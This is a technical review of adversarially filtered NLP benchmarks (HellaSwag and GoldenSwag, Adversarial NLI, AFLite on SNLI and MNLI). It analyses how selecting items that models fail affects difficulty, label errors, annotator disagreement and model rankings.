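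Chizhov and colleagues used their checks to build GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of 1,525 items, only 15% of the validation set. About two thirds of the validation items come from WikiHow, and the rest are ActivityNet video captions, which describe people in activities such as shaving, lifting weights and playing lacrosse. Few of the captions passed the checks, so GoldenSwag comes almost entirely from WikiHow and consists mostly of advice.

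The difference between a model's HellaSwag and GoldenSwag scores therefore reflects the loss of ActivityNet items as well as the removal of noise. Dropping the ActivityNet items alone would raise GPT-4's HellaSwag score from 95.3% to 98.0% and lower BERT-Large's from 47.3% to 45.0%. To isolate the effect of the cleaning, one would need to compare GoldenSwag with the WikiHow items that failed the checks, or at least with an equally large random sample of WikiHow items.

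HellaSwag has no easy half, because its filter chose the wrong endings for every item, whereas ARC's filter left an Easy Set. Anyone who uses HellaSwag as the hard part of an easy-to-hard experiment has to find the easy items elsewhere.

BERT scored about 12 points lower on HellaSwag when it trained on SWAG, the obvious choice for an easier training set, than when it trained on HellaSwag itself. Any of several differences between the datasets could account for some of that gap. SWAG has film captions and no WikiHow articles, its endings are shorter, and a different model wrote its distractors.

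A closer match would keep HellaSwag's contexts and right endings but draw the wrong endings at random from GPT's unfiltered output, which holds the topic and source constant. These items would certainly be easier, since BERT started at 70% to 90% on WikiHow items of this kind. But that is probably because the wrong endings are easier to recognise as machine-written, and a model trained on them might learn mainly to recognise GPT's style.

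One could also sort the existing items by whether a newer model fails them. If that model were GPT-4, nearly three quarters of the hard items would come from ActivityNet, where Surge AI found the most errors, and most of the easy items would come from WikiHow.

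## How people write questions to fool a model in Adversarial NLI

In Adversarial NLI, people write hypotheses and see how the filter model labels each one, so they can learn which tricks work and adjust. HellaSwag's filter model could only select from endings that GPT had already written. Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI in three rounds, training a stronger filter model before each new round.

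### From a passage to a test item

A worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, receives a short passage as the premise and a target label. The instructions describe the three labels as "definitely correct" (entailment), "definitely incorrect" (contradiction) and neither (neutral). The worker writes a hypothesis to fit the target label and sees the probability the model gives each label. If the model answers correctly, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Once the model gets a hypothesis wrong, the worker explains why it probably failed, and the job ends.

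Two other people then label the hypothesis. If both choose the target label, the item passes. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie. When two checkers agree on a different label, the item goes into the training set with their label. When no two agree, Nie and colleagues discard the item. Writers receive a bonus only for hypotheses that fool the model and pass the check, so a wrong label earns them no bonus unless the checkers make the same mistake.

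One item from the second round has a passage that defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model labeled it entailment, perhaps because most of the words appear in the passage. The first checker chose contradiction, the second chose neutral, and a third chose contradiction, so the item went into the development set, which researchers use for testing alongside the test set.

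The second checker's objection was reasonable, because people do throw knives and axes, and the passage doesn't say that melee weapons are useless at a distance. An item can pass this procedure even if one reader in three rejects its label.

### The three rounds

The first filter model was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. The later rounds used several versions of RoBERTa-Large, trained from different random starting points, and the system picked one at random each turn. FEVER, in the table below, is a fact-checking dataset.

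| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | the same, plus FEVER and round 1 | the same, plus round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to articles and others |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test items | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
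| Hypotheses that fooled the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Fooled it, and checkers confirmed the label | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Fooled it, but checkers did not confirm the label | 11.4% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Unconfirmed share of those that fooled it | 38% | 51% | 51% |
| Average tries per confirmed item | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Model failures that other people confirmed fell by more than half between the first two rounds, but unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter. This is expected when the filter model improves, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes but still fails on items with wrong labels. Without the human check, about half of the hard items in rounds 2 and 3 would have had a label that other people did not accept.

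Nie and colleagues also report that checkers agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about as often as for SNLI and MNLI. This figure can't cover every hypothesis they checked. In round 1, 38% of hypotheses failed the check, and at most one in three checkers agreed with the writer on each of those, so overall agreement could not have been above 75%. The figure presumably covers only the hypotheses that passed, so it doesn't show that hypotheses written to fool a model are as clear as ordinary ones.

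Only the development and test sets consist entirely of confirmed failures. The training sets also contain hypotheses that the filter model answered correctly, and nobody checked the labels of those. Based on the published error rates, only about 6% or 7% of the training items both fooled the filter model and passed the label check. Someone who trains on this data and tests on the test set is therefore training mostly on items that the filter model answered correctly.

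### Why the rounds are not a difficulty scale

Models trained on the whole dataset score lower on each successive round, and Nie and colleagues describe the rounds as increasingly difficult. Researchers might therefore be tempted to use them as easy, medium and hard questions.

The rounds are hard to compare because several things changed each time. Between rounds 1 and 2, Nie and colleagues replaced the filter model, gave it more training data, allowed twice as many tries and raised the pay. Between rounds 2 and 3, they added training data again and brought in new kinds of text. About a fifth of the round 3 items use Wikipedia passages, which allows a partial comparison. The rate of confirmed failures on Wikipedia passages fell from 8.1% in round 2 to 6.9% in round 3, while the rate on the other round 3 texts was about 9%. So the model became harder to fool on Wikipedia, but the new texts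 raised the overall rate slightly.

The content of the items changed too. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), one expert spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development items with the kinds of reasoning that lead to the official label. The scheme has 40 tags under a few broad types, and an item can have more than one tag.

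| Type of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (negation, comparison, synonyms, cause and effect) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference (who or what a word refers to) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky (wordplay, changed word order, implied meaning) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

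One example of the last type pairs a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost with the hypothesis that the lamppost was stationary. An example of wordplay is a hypothesis about Margaret Astrid Lindholm Ogden, whose initials can be rearranged to spell "loam".

A second expert tagged 200 of the items and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about the broad types and 75% of those about the finer tags. The 75% is less impressive than it looks, because two people who each applied a tag to a random 10% of items would agree 82% of the time, mostly on items where neither applied it.

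Williams and colleagues suggest that the collection procedure caused some of the changes between rounds. If the first filter model is bad with numbers, writers will exploit this. The next model trains on their items and improves, so fewer hypotheses about numbers fool it. This is plausible, but it explains little of the fall in the share of items involving numbers, from 40.8% in round 1 to 20.3% in round 3. Their separate figures for each kind of text imply that about 40% of the Wikipedia items in round 3 involve numbers, roughly the same as in round 1, compared with 3.5% of the fiction items. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and most of the texts added in round 3 don't.

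The later rise in basic reasoning also seems to come from the new texts, since the share on Wikipedia is about 42% in round 3 and 41% in round 2. Round 3 has only 200 Wikipedia items in the development set, so the 42% could be off by several points. The source of passages did not change during the earlier rise, from 31% to 41%, so the change of filter model may well explain it.

The same problem affects the ranking of item types by difficulty. Williams and colleagues conclude that reference is the hardest type overall, followed by tricky items and those that need outside facts. For instance, one of the round 3 filter models gave the correct label an average probability of 0.41 on reference items and 0.52 on items with numbers. But many of the number items come from round 1, and this model had trained on round 1 data. On round 3 items alone, numbers have the lowest average, at 0.20, and the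 other four types are between 0.23 and 0.25.

Even the round 3 figures don't show what is hard for the model in general, because the test items are all ones it got wrong. If it failed on 5% of hypotheses about numbers and 20% of those about reference, the test items would still consist of failures of both kinds. Comparing the difficulty of the types requires the failure rate for each among all the hypotheses people wrote, including those the model got right, but Williams and colleagues tagged only the confirmed failures.

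### Scores below chance

Each label accounts for a third of the test items, so a model that guesses should get about 33%. Some models do worse.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI (filter for round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 (filter for round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
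| RoBERTa, plus round 2 (filter for round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, all of these and round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet, all of these and round 3 | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

BERT scores 0.0% on the round 1 test set because only items it had failed could enter that set. The RoBERTa models used as filters score above zero on their own rounds because a hypothesis had to fool only the version the system picked on that turn.

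If items are simply too difficult, a model should end up guessing. To score 20%, it has to choose wrong answers more often than it would by guessing. Selecting items that the model itself got wrong has this effect, as it did with ARC's search solver. For example, a model that repeats the filter model's mistake on 39% of the items and guesses on the rest will score about 20%.

Scores may also fall below chance because writers set traps that catch many models, such as a false hypothesis made up of words from the passage. BERT's scores of about 29% in rounds 2 and 3 suggest some of this, because BERT was not the filter model in those rounds. But RoBERTa trained on the same data does even worse, although it beats BERT on SNLI, on MNLI and on round 1. This is more likely because people chose these items by watching RoBERTa fail than because the questions are harder, since difficulty alone would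 not normally make the better model do worse.

Training on the whole dataset doesn't entirely remove the handicap. RoBERTa then beats XLNet, another language model of the time, by 6 points on round 1, but trails it by 2 points on round 2, which could be random variation, and by 4 on round 3. Nie and colleagues noticed this and concluded that the models have different weaknesses. They also argue that the question writers found weaknesses of a whole class of model, because several versions of RoBERTa all score below chance. That is fair if the class is RoBERTa, but the evidence is weaker for a broader class, because the versions shared their original training on general text and differed only in the last stage.

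Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a wider range of models, all trained on SNLI and MNLI. On round 1, about half were at chance and the stronger ones were well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, most were at chance, apart from the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model from the same broad family. RoBERTa-Large was markedly below chance. They take this as a sign that the procedure makes items harder for every model, but most of all for the filter model. They are cautious about this conclusion because the dataset has only two kinds of filter model, and they recommend against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model that helped create it.

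A model that scores near 33% may not be guessing. It could reliably answer some items correctly and be misled on others by the same tricks that misled RoBERTa, so that its average lands near 33%. One would have to compare the models' answers item by item to distinguish this from guessing.

The later rounds stayed difficult for much larger models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. The largest was Llama 3.1 405B, and far stronger models have come out since. None of the six got above 70% on round 3, even with worked examples in the prompt, so quirks of RoBERTa can't be the only reason the items are hard. It's unclear how much of the remaining 30% is due to difficulty and how much to disagreement about the labels.

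### How often people disagree

Williams and colleagues' expert disagreed with the official label on 3.3% of the development items in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. Another 3% or so seemed ambiguous. These rates are low for items that a model failed, but they come from one person who was explaining the official labels, and knowing a label probably makes it easier to accept. The expert also tagged some items as debatable, often because they contain opinions. Debatable items were about three times as common in round 3 as in round 1, and they were the hardest kind of plausibility item for the round 3 filter model.

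Some labels have gone out of date. One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the official label is entailment. Both checkers agreed with that label, which was correct in 2019 if the title can refer to both films at once. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that knows the date and answers contradiction will be marked wrong. Nie and colleagues note that most of the numerical items involve dates and ages, but nobody seems to have counted how many labels depend on the year.

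Labels from many people for each test item would measure disagreement better than one expert's judgement. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected 100 labels per item, but only for SNLI, MNLI and abductive NLI (αNLI), which is a different dataset from Adversarial NLI (ANLI). The 500 items that Weber-Genzel and colleagues studied come from MNLI. These are also the main relabelled datasets that *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) discusses in its survey of the field. There doesn't seem to be a comparable relabelling of Adversarial NLI from 2025 or 2026, so the rate of ambiguity in its test sets is still uncertain.

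### What the writers and checkers add

The best argument for adversarial collection is that the check removes so many doubtful labels. A strong model's failures on an ordinary dataset show what happens without it. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's mistakes on MNLI, and in every case the label was open to some interpretation. In one, the model chose the label that most of 100 people preferred, but MNLI's official label was different. "Open to some interpretation" is a looser standard than the Adversarial NLI expert used, so the two results can't be compared directly, but the looser standard seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

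Checking removes only slightly more hypotheses when people write to fool a model than when they write without one. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of collection in three versions: with no model, with a fixed model, and with one updated after every round. Each version produced 11,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages, and at least three people checked each hypothesis. The check removed 30% of the hypotheses written with no model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the updated one. The rejection rate was higher in Adversarial NLI, even though Wallace and colleagues required more agreement among checkers, probably because Nie and colleagues checked only the hypotheses that had fooled the model.

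Writers can also find failures that a fixed pool of questions doesn't contain. ARC's solvers could fail only the questions that exam boards had written. A person who sees a model mishandle one sentence can write another that goes further, and can write about things exam boards are unlikely to cover, such as rearranging somebody's initials. Wallace and colleagues found that hypotheses written against the updated model were longer than those written with no model (12.1 words against 10.1) and more varied in vocabulary and grammar.

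The wording of hypotheses written to fool a model also revealed less about the label. In this two-label study, a classifier given only the hypothesis got 69.7% of them right, compared with 75.4% of those written without a model. Annotation artifacts don't disappear, though. In Adversarial NLI, a RoBERTa model trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, well above chance. Including the passages raised these scores by only about two points. Nie and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence of how difficult the test sets are, but it also means that the model needed only the hypothesis for most of its performance on those rounds.

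Some of the new failures also depend on strained wording. In one item from round 1, the passage says that a Mexican journalist was assassinated, and the hypothesis is that another individual "laid waste to" him. Both checkers accepted this as an entailment. The worker guessed that the model did not recognise the phrase, but English speakers normally use it of cities, not people, so failing this item is weak evidence that a model did not understand the passage.

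### Training on questions written to fool a model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised experiment to test how training on such data affects models. They randomly assigned 741 writers to three groups. Each writer read short Wikipedia passages and wrote questions that could be answered with a phrase from the passage. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model. All three groups received the same base pay and worked from the same set of passages, and the first two got a bonus of 15 cents for each question the model failed.

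Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of equal size for each model. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model. The second contained the same number of questions for each passage, drawn at random from all those people had written to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded. The third drew on the questions people had written without a model. Comparing the first two sets separates the effect of keeping only the model's failures from the effect of asking people to write adversarially.

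| | No model | Written to fool BERT, random sample | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions starting with "what" (of 1,130) | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Questions starting with "who" | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| Questions starting with "when" | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| BERT's exact answers on BioASQ after training | 35.1% | 30.3% | 23.5% |
| RoBERTa's exact answers on DROP after training | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |

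BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers asked for them less often, and such questions were even rarer among those that fooled it. The selection changed the mix of questions in the dataset, even though everyone wrote about the same passages.

Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets than models trained on ordinary questions. RoBERTa got 21.9% of answers exactly right on a test set that other researchers had written to fool it, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On most other data, the adversarially trained models did worse. BERT trained on ordinary questions did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets, including the biomedical dataset BioASQ. Adversarial training helped on DROP, which people also wrote to defeat a model and which requires a lot of arithmetic.

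The random sample also generally gave better results than the questions that had fooled the model. This suggests that keeping only those questions does some harm beyond any effect of asking people to write adversarially. Wrong answers from the writers may be part of the reason. Kaushik and colleagues did not test this separately, but they had other people check only about a fifth of the questions, so the writers' mistakes could easily be more common among those that fooled the model.

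All of this comes from question answering and a single round of collection, so it may not carry over to Adversarial NLI. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with an equal amount of their own, RoBERTa's scores on SNLI and MNLI hardly changed.

Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds partly to see whether more rounds would help. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on hypotheses written against the updated model made 26% fewer test errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Experts had written the test set without trying to fool any model, but it used the same ten passages. On two NLI test sets with other texts, the three kinds of training data worked about equally well.

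## Deleting the easy items from a finished dataset: AFLite

AFLite takes a finished dataset and deletes the items whose labels are easiest to predict. Nobody writes or checks items during this process, so there are no reviewers to catch wrong labels, as there are in Adversarial NLI. The method was introduced with WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about common sense. Le Bras and colleagues then tested it on larger datasets, mainly SNLI.

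### How it scores and removes items

On SNLI it works as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the items, then discard that tenth.
2. Run every remaining item through this model and record the numbers in its last layer before the output. These numbers are the item's representation, and they stay fixed from now on.
3. Choose 50,000 items at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict their labels from their representations, and let it predict the labels of all the other items. Do this 64 times, with a new random choice each time.
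4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that match the official label.
5. Delete the 10,000 items with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the remaining items until a round finds fewer than 10,000 that reach 0.75.

Suppose 64 classifiers predict an item's label and 58 of them match the official one. The item scores 58/64, or 0.91, and AFLite deletes it once its score is among the 10,000 highest. An item with 47 matches scores 0.73 and stays. An item can therefore survive AFLite even if the classifiers get it right most of the time, whereas the items kept in ARC are ones the filter model failed.

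(An item usually gets fewer than 64 predictions, because a classifier doesn't predict the items it trained on. On SNLI the number is about 58 in the first round and about 30 near the end.)

The repetition matters because deleting the items that fit one clue can create another, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out. The next classifiers can learn the new clue, and the next round deletes items that fit it. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items. It scored 62.6% after the full procedure, which left the same number of items.

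Formally, the aim is to find a subset S, of at least a given size, on which the classifiers do as badly as possible on items they haven't trained on. Their expected accuracy is the average of the predictability scores p(i):

accuracy(S) = (1/|S|) Σ p(i)

There are far too many subsets to try them all, so AFLite deletes the items with the highest scores, retrains its classifiers on the rest and repeats. The formula that defines the best subset uses the dataset's official labels without checking whether they are correct, so a dataset with random labels would come close to the ideal result.

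### Does filtered data make better training data?

Le Bras and colleagues wanted to remove artifacts so that models would learn the task instead of the dataset's quirks. They therefore tested models on data other people had collected separately, which is less likely to share SNLI's artifacts.

The clearest gains came on HANS, a set of NLI items whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will get many of them wrong. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the items where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

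| The hypothesis reuses | All of SNLI (550,000 items) | Random 182,000 | AFLite's 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| An unbroken run of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| A complete phrase | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

These are large gains from training on a third of the data, although the last row varies a lot between training runs. Part of the improvement may come from the mix of labels. Filtered SNLI has many more neutral items than contradictions, so a model trained on it may answer "neutral" more readily. That would raise its score on these items, where "entailment" is never the right answer, even if the model understood the sentences no better.

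Training on the filtered data instead of all of SNLI made little difference on two other collections of NLI tests. Four of the seven scores rose and three fell, all by less than 3 points. On Adversarial NLI, a model trained on filtered SNLI and then on Adversarial NLI's own training data gained 6.6 points on round 1, 0.8 on round 2 and 2.7 on round 3. There is no random subset to compare with here.

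For images, filtering was better than deleting at random but much worse than deleting nothing. The best classifier scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A after training on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on everything.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) compared AFLite with other ways of choosing a third of WinoGrande's training data. On a separate test of the same kind, the model trained on AFLite's third scored 86.6% and the model trained on a random third scored 85.6%, and each score varied by about half a point between runs. So the evidence that filtering helps training is good when the test targets known shortcuts and fairly thin otherwise.

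### What happened to the scores on SNLI

Filtering made SNLI much harder for models, and the effect was larger with better representations. ESIM, in the table below, is an older type of network.

| Representations from | Training items left | RoBERTa's accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 550,000 | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 138,000 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 80.3% |
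| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost, since training on 92,000 randomly chosen items gave 88.3%. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that scores on the original dataset overstated what models could do, and they emphasise that human accuracy remains high.

But the human figure comes from the five labels collected for each SNLI test item, and an item has an official label only if at least three of the five agree. Human accuracy measured this way can't fall below 60%, however bad the items are, while model accuracy can. People's error rate also nearly doubled, from 11.9% to 22.2%, so something besides artifacts must distinguish the items AFLite kept from those it removed.

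Le Bras and colleagues print six of the surviving items as examples of more subtle meaning. In one, people are throwing tomatoes at each other, and the hypothesis that they are having a food fight is labelled an entailment. This is a good example because the two sentences share few words. In another, an older gentleman is speaking at a podium, the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech", and the official label is neutral. Many careful readers would call this an entailment. In a third, a player kicks a ball towards the goal, the hypothesis is "A player passing the ball", and the official label is contradiction. Six examples are too few to estimate a rate, but it is a bit worrying that two of them have such disputable labels.

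### Eighteen filter models compared

Phang and colleagues examined how the choice of filter model affects a test. They used 18 models, from a small one trained on very little text to the largest versions of DeBERTa, and four datasets: MNLI, SNLI, and the multiple-choice sets Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They trained the 64 classifiers on training items only and deleted predictable items from the test. They also separately trained each of the 18 models on the full training set and evaluated it on every filtered test.

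Stronger filter models generally made the tests harder for all models. Most models score between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest of the 18 models, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. Results on SNLI were similar. On the two multiple-choice sets, most models stayed far above chance, perhaps because they had more room to improve there and the classifiers recognised fewer of the items.

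The items AFLite kept were also the ones people disagreed on. Five people had labelled each item in MNLI and SNLI, and the table shows how often they agreed.

| Filter model | Agreement on MNLI survivors | Agreement on SNLI survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Weakest (a small MiniBERTa) | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 73.2% | 73.2% |

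Agreement on the items deleted in the first round was about 90% whichever model did the filtering.

These agreement figures again can't go below 60%, assuming they measure the share of annotators who chose the official label. An average of 73.2% then means that at most a third of the remaining items had a unanimous label. On MNLI, the share of dissenting votes rose from 11.5% to 26.8%. The number of items left in MNLI and SNLI did not fall steadily as the filter model improved, so agreement did not drop only because fewer items were kept.

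### Rankings and the penalty for the filter model

The ranking of the 18 models changed with the model used for filtering. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to score higher, but on MNLI and SNLI, filtering with the strongest models scrambled the ranking.

Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining items may be so hard that every model is close to guessing. With all 18 models scoring between about 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a margin of error of about 3 points. Either way, such a test is unsuitable for deciding which of two similar models is better.

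Chance doesn't explain everything, though. Phang and colleagues checked how each model's rank changed when the filter used representations from that same pretrained model. Nearly all the models fell, typically by several places, and none rose. Chance alone would move some of the weaker models up as well as moving the best ones down.

The filtering model and the tested model were trained separately on the task, so the weaknesses they share probably come from their original training on general text. RoBERTa's below-chance scores on Adversarial NLI have a similar explanation. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several models to spread the penalty, but note that this wouldn't help with low agreement, which every filter model produced.

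### Three explanations for low agreement

When people disagree about an item, it may be difficult enough that careful people make mistakes, it may be ambiguous, or its label may be wrong. Phang and colleagues mention all three possibilities and say they can't tell which applies.

Suppose three of five people chose neutral and two chose entailment. The two may have missed something subtle, both answers may be defensible, or the three may have made the same careless mistake. The votes look the same in each case, so telling the cases apart requires asking people for their reasons or having them look again.

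Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from real disagreement in 500 disputed MNLI items. Counting each different label once per item, the annotators gave 878 labels, 378 more than one per item, and later withdrew 129 of them. So about a third of the extra labels were mistakes, and the other two thirds were disagreements that the annotators stood by. AFLite didn't select these items, and the items it keeps may not divide the same way, but the result is a reason to doubt that low agreement is mostly error.

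Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *WANLI* after reading items on which two annotators had disagreed. In one, the premise says that violent crime has dropped by almost half, and the hypothesis says that it has not dropped by half. One annotator chose entailment and the other contradiction, depending on whether "almost half" means "not half" or "basically half". Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random as the official one. No classifier can reliably predict a label picked at random, so AFLite would tend to keep items like this.

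### Why wrong labels look like useful items

AFLite's benefits and errors both come from keeping items that a classifier fails. A classifier that relies on an artifact fails items where the artifact points to the wrong answer, and these are the items that teach a model not to rely on the artifact. The classifier also fails items where the artifact points to the right answer but the official label is wrong.

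Suppose the premise is that a dog is asleep on a sofa, and the classifiers have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they find "not":

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Official label | Classifiers predict | AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is not on the sofa | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction | deletes it |
| The dog is not running | entailment | entailment | contradiction | keeps it |
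| The dog is not on the sofa | contradiction | entailment | contradiction | keeps it |

The second item is the kind AFLite should keep and the third is worthless, but both have low predictability scores because the score depends only on the official label and the prediction. Changing the threshold or adding classifiers wouldn't separate them.

AFLite can also delete easy items that contain no artifacts, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. Its representations come from a model that takes both the premise and the hypothesis as input, so a classifier may predict a label because the representations capture the item's meaning. Deleting these correctly labelled items raises the share of wrong labels among those that remain, as in Guo's ImageNet results.

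One of Le Bras and colleagues' experiments seems to show the opposite. They generated a synthetic dataset of points in two classes, added an artificial clue to three quarters of them, and flipped the labels of some points that had the clue. AFLite deleted most of the flipped points. This makes sense if the clue matched the flipped label, because the classifiers could then predict that label from the clue. If the clue had matched the true label, the flipped points should have survived. AFLite can therefore remove mislabeled items whose labels fit an artifact, but not those whose labels go against one.

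Swayamdipta and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many of the items a model fails are mislabelled. They trained RoBERTa on a dataset and recorded the probability it gave each item's official label after every pass through the data. They flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and trained a simple detector to recognise the flipped items by their low average probability. The detector flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 items. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without knowing which items it had flagged. They judged 76% of the flagged items mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

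If AFLite kept all of SNLI's flagged items, the bad ones would make up roughly 11% of the 92,000 items that remain, not counting any the detector missed. This is a rough guess, because the sample was small and nobody has checked which flagged items AFLite keeps.

Yet items with a low average probability were also good training data. A model trained on the third of WinoGrande that was hardest for RoBERTa scored 87.2% on the separate test, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for the whole dataset. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) has a model concentrate on items that a weaker model gets confidently wrong, and reports that most of these items also have a low average probability. The useful items apparently outweigh the bad labels in training, but in a test every wrong label counts against a model that answers correctly.

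The low probabilities are much less help in telling a wrong label from a fair disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked their 878 labels by several such measures and checked the 100 most suspicious. Between 18 and 24 of these were errors, depending on the measure, compared with about 15 expected in a random 100. Using GPT-4, which was given the annotators' explanations, turned up 46 errors, and counting the other annotators' approvals turned up 47. The probability measures were at somewhat of a disadvantage because they came from a small model that wasn't given the explanations, but AFLite's classifiers aren't given explanations either.

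### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Phang and colleagues see some use in low-agreement items but argue that scoring them against a single official answer is a mistake. One could instead collect more labels for these items and test whether a model predicts how people's answers divide.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* collected 100 labels per item and found that models' accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed to about 50% where they disagreed most. Most of the remaining errors were on low-agreement items. A higher score on those items may only mean that a model is better at guessing which label most people chose.

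On one of these items, 72 people chose entailment, 25 neutral and 3 contradiction. Suppose one model gives these labels probabilities of 70%, 27% and 3%, and another gives 99%, 1% and 0%. Both are correct by the usual standard. Adding up the absolute differences from the human percentages and halving the total gives an error of 2 points for the first model and 27 for the second.

This handles ambiguity well, but it needs far more than the five labels per item that SNLI and MNLI provide. With five labels, a 60% share has a standard error of 22 percentage points. It also doesn't remove mistakes. If some of the 25 people who chose neutral misread the sentence, a model gets credit for predicting their misreading.

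*From Ground Truth to Measurement* also recommends scoring against the spread of annotators' labels for tasks like NLI. It found that whether annotators later rejected their own labels depended much more on the annotator than on the item, and that some pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's reasoning. On this view, collecting more votes wouldn't make people converge on one answer. But there were only four annotators, so one unusually strict person could account for much of the pattern.

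Models may not be good at this task either. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) found that the language models of the time didn't match the spread of human answers and did worst where people disagreed most. This may not hold for current models.

### Are these effects still there with current models?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 18-model comparison with language models from 2025 or 2026. All 18 models are far weaker than today's, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

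The drop in agreement should persist or get worse as models improve. This fits what Madaan and colleagues found on MNLI, where debatable labels were behind Llama 3.1 405B's mistakes. Memorisation could weaken the effect. Weber-Genzel and colleagues note that GPT models had already seen MNLI's sentence pairs in training. A model that had also memorised the official labels could predict even the wrong ones, and AFLite would then delete those items.

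Benchmark makers still select questions by a model's failures. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, kept a question only if Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 60% of the points on a checklist over five attempts. It then used the same scores to sort the remaining questions into Easy, Medium and Hard, so these labels could well change with a different filter model.

Recent checks on such selections test something slightly different from what Phang and colleagues did. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that the ranking of leading models hardly changed when the cutoff for including a question moved, but this doesn't show how a different filter model would affect the ranking. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, considers whether its filter models have an unfair advantage, whereas AFLite puts its own filter models at a disadvantage.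 Only one model version both filtered the JMedEthicBench questions and took the test, which is too few to measure a general effect.

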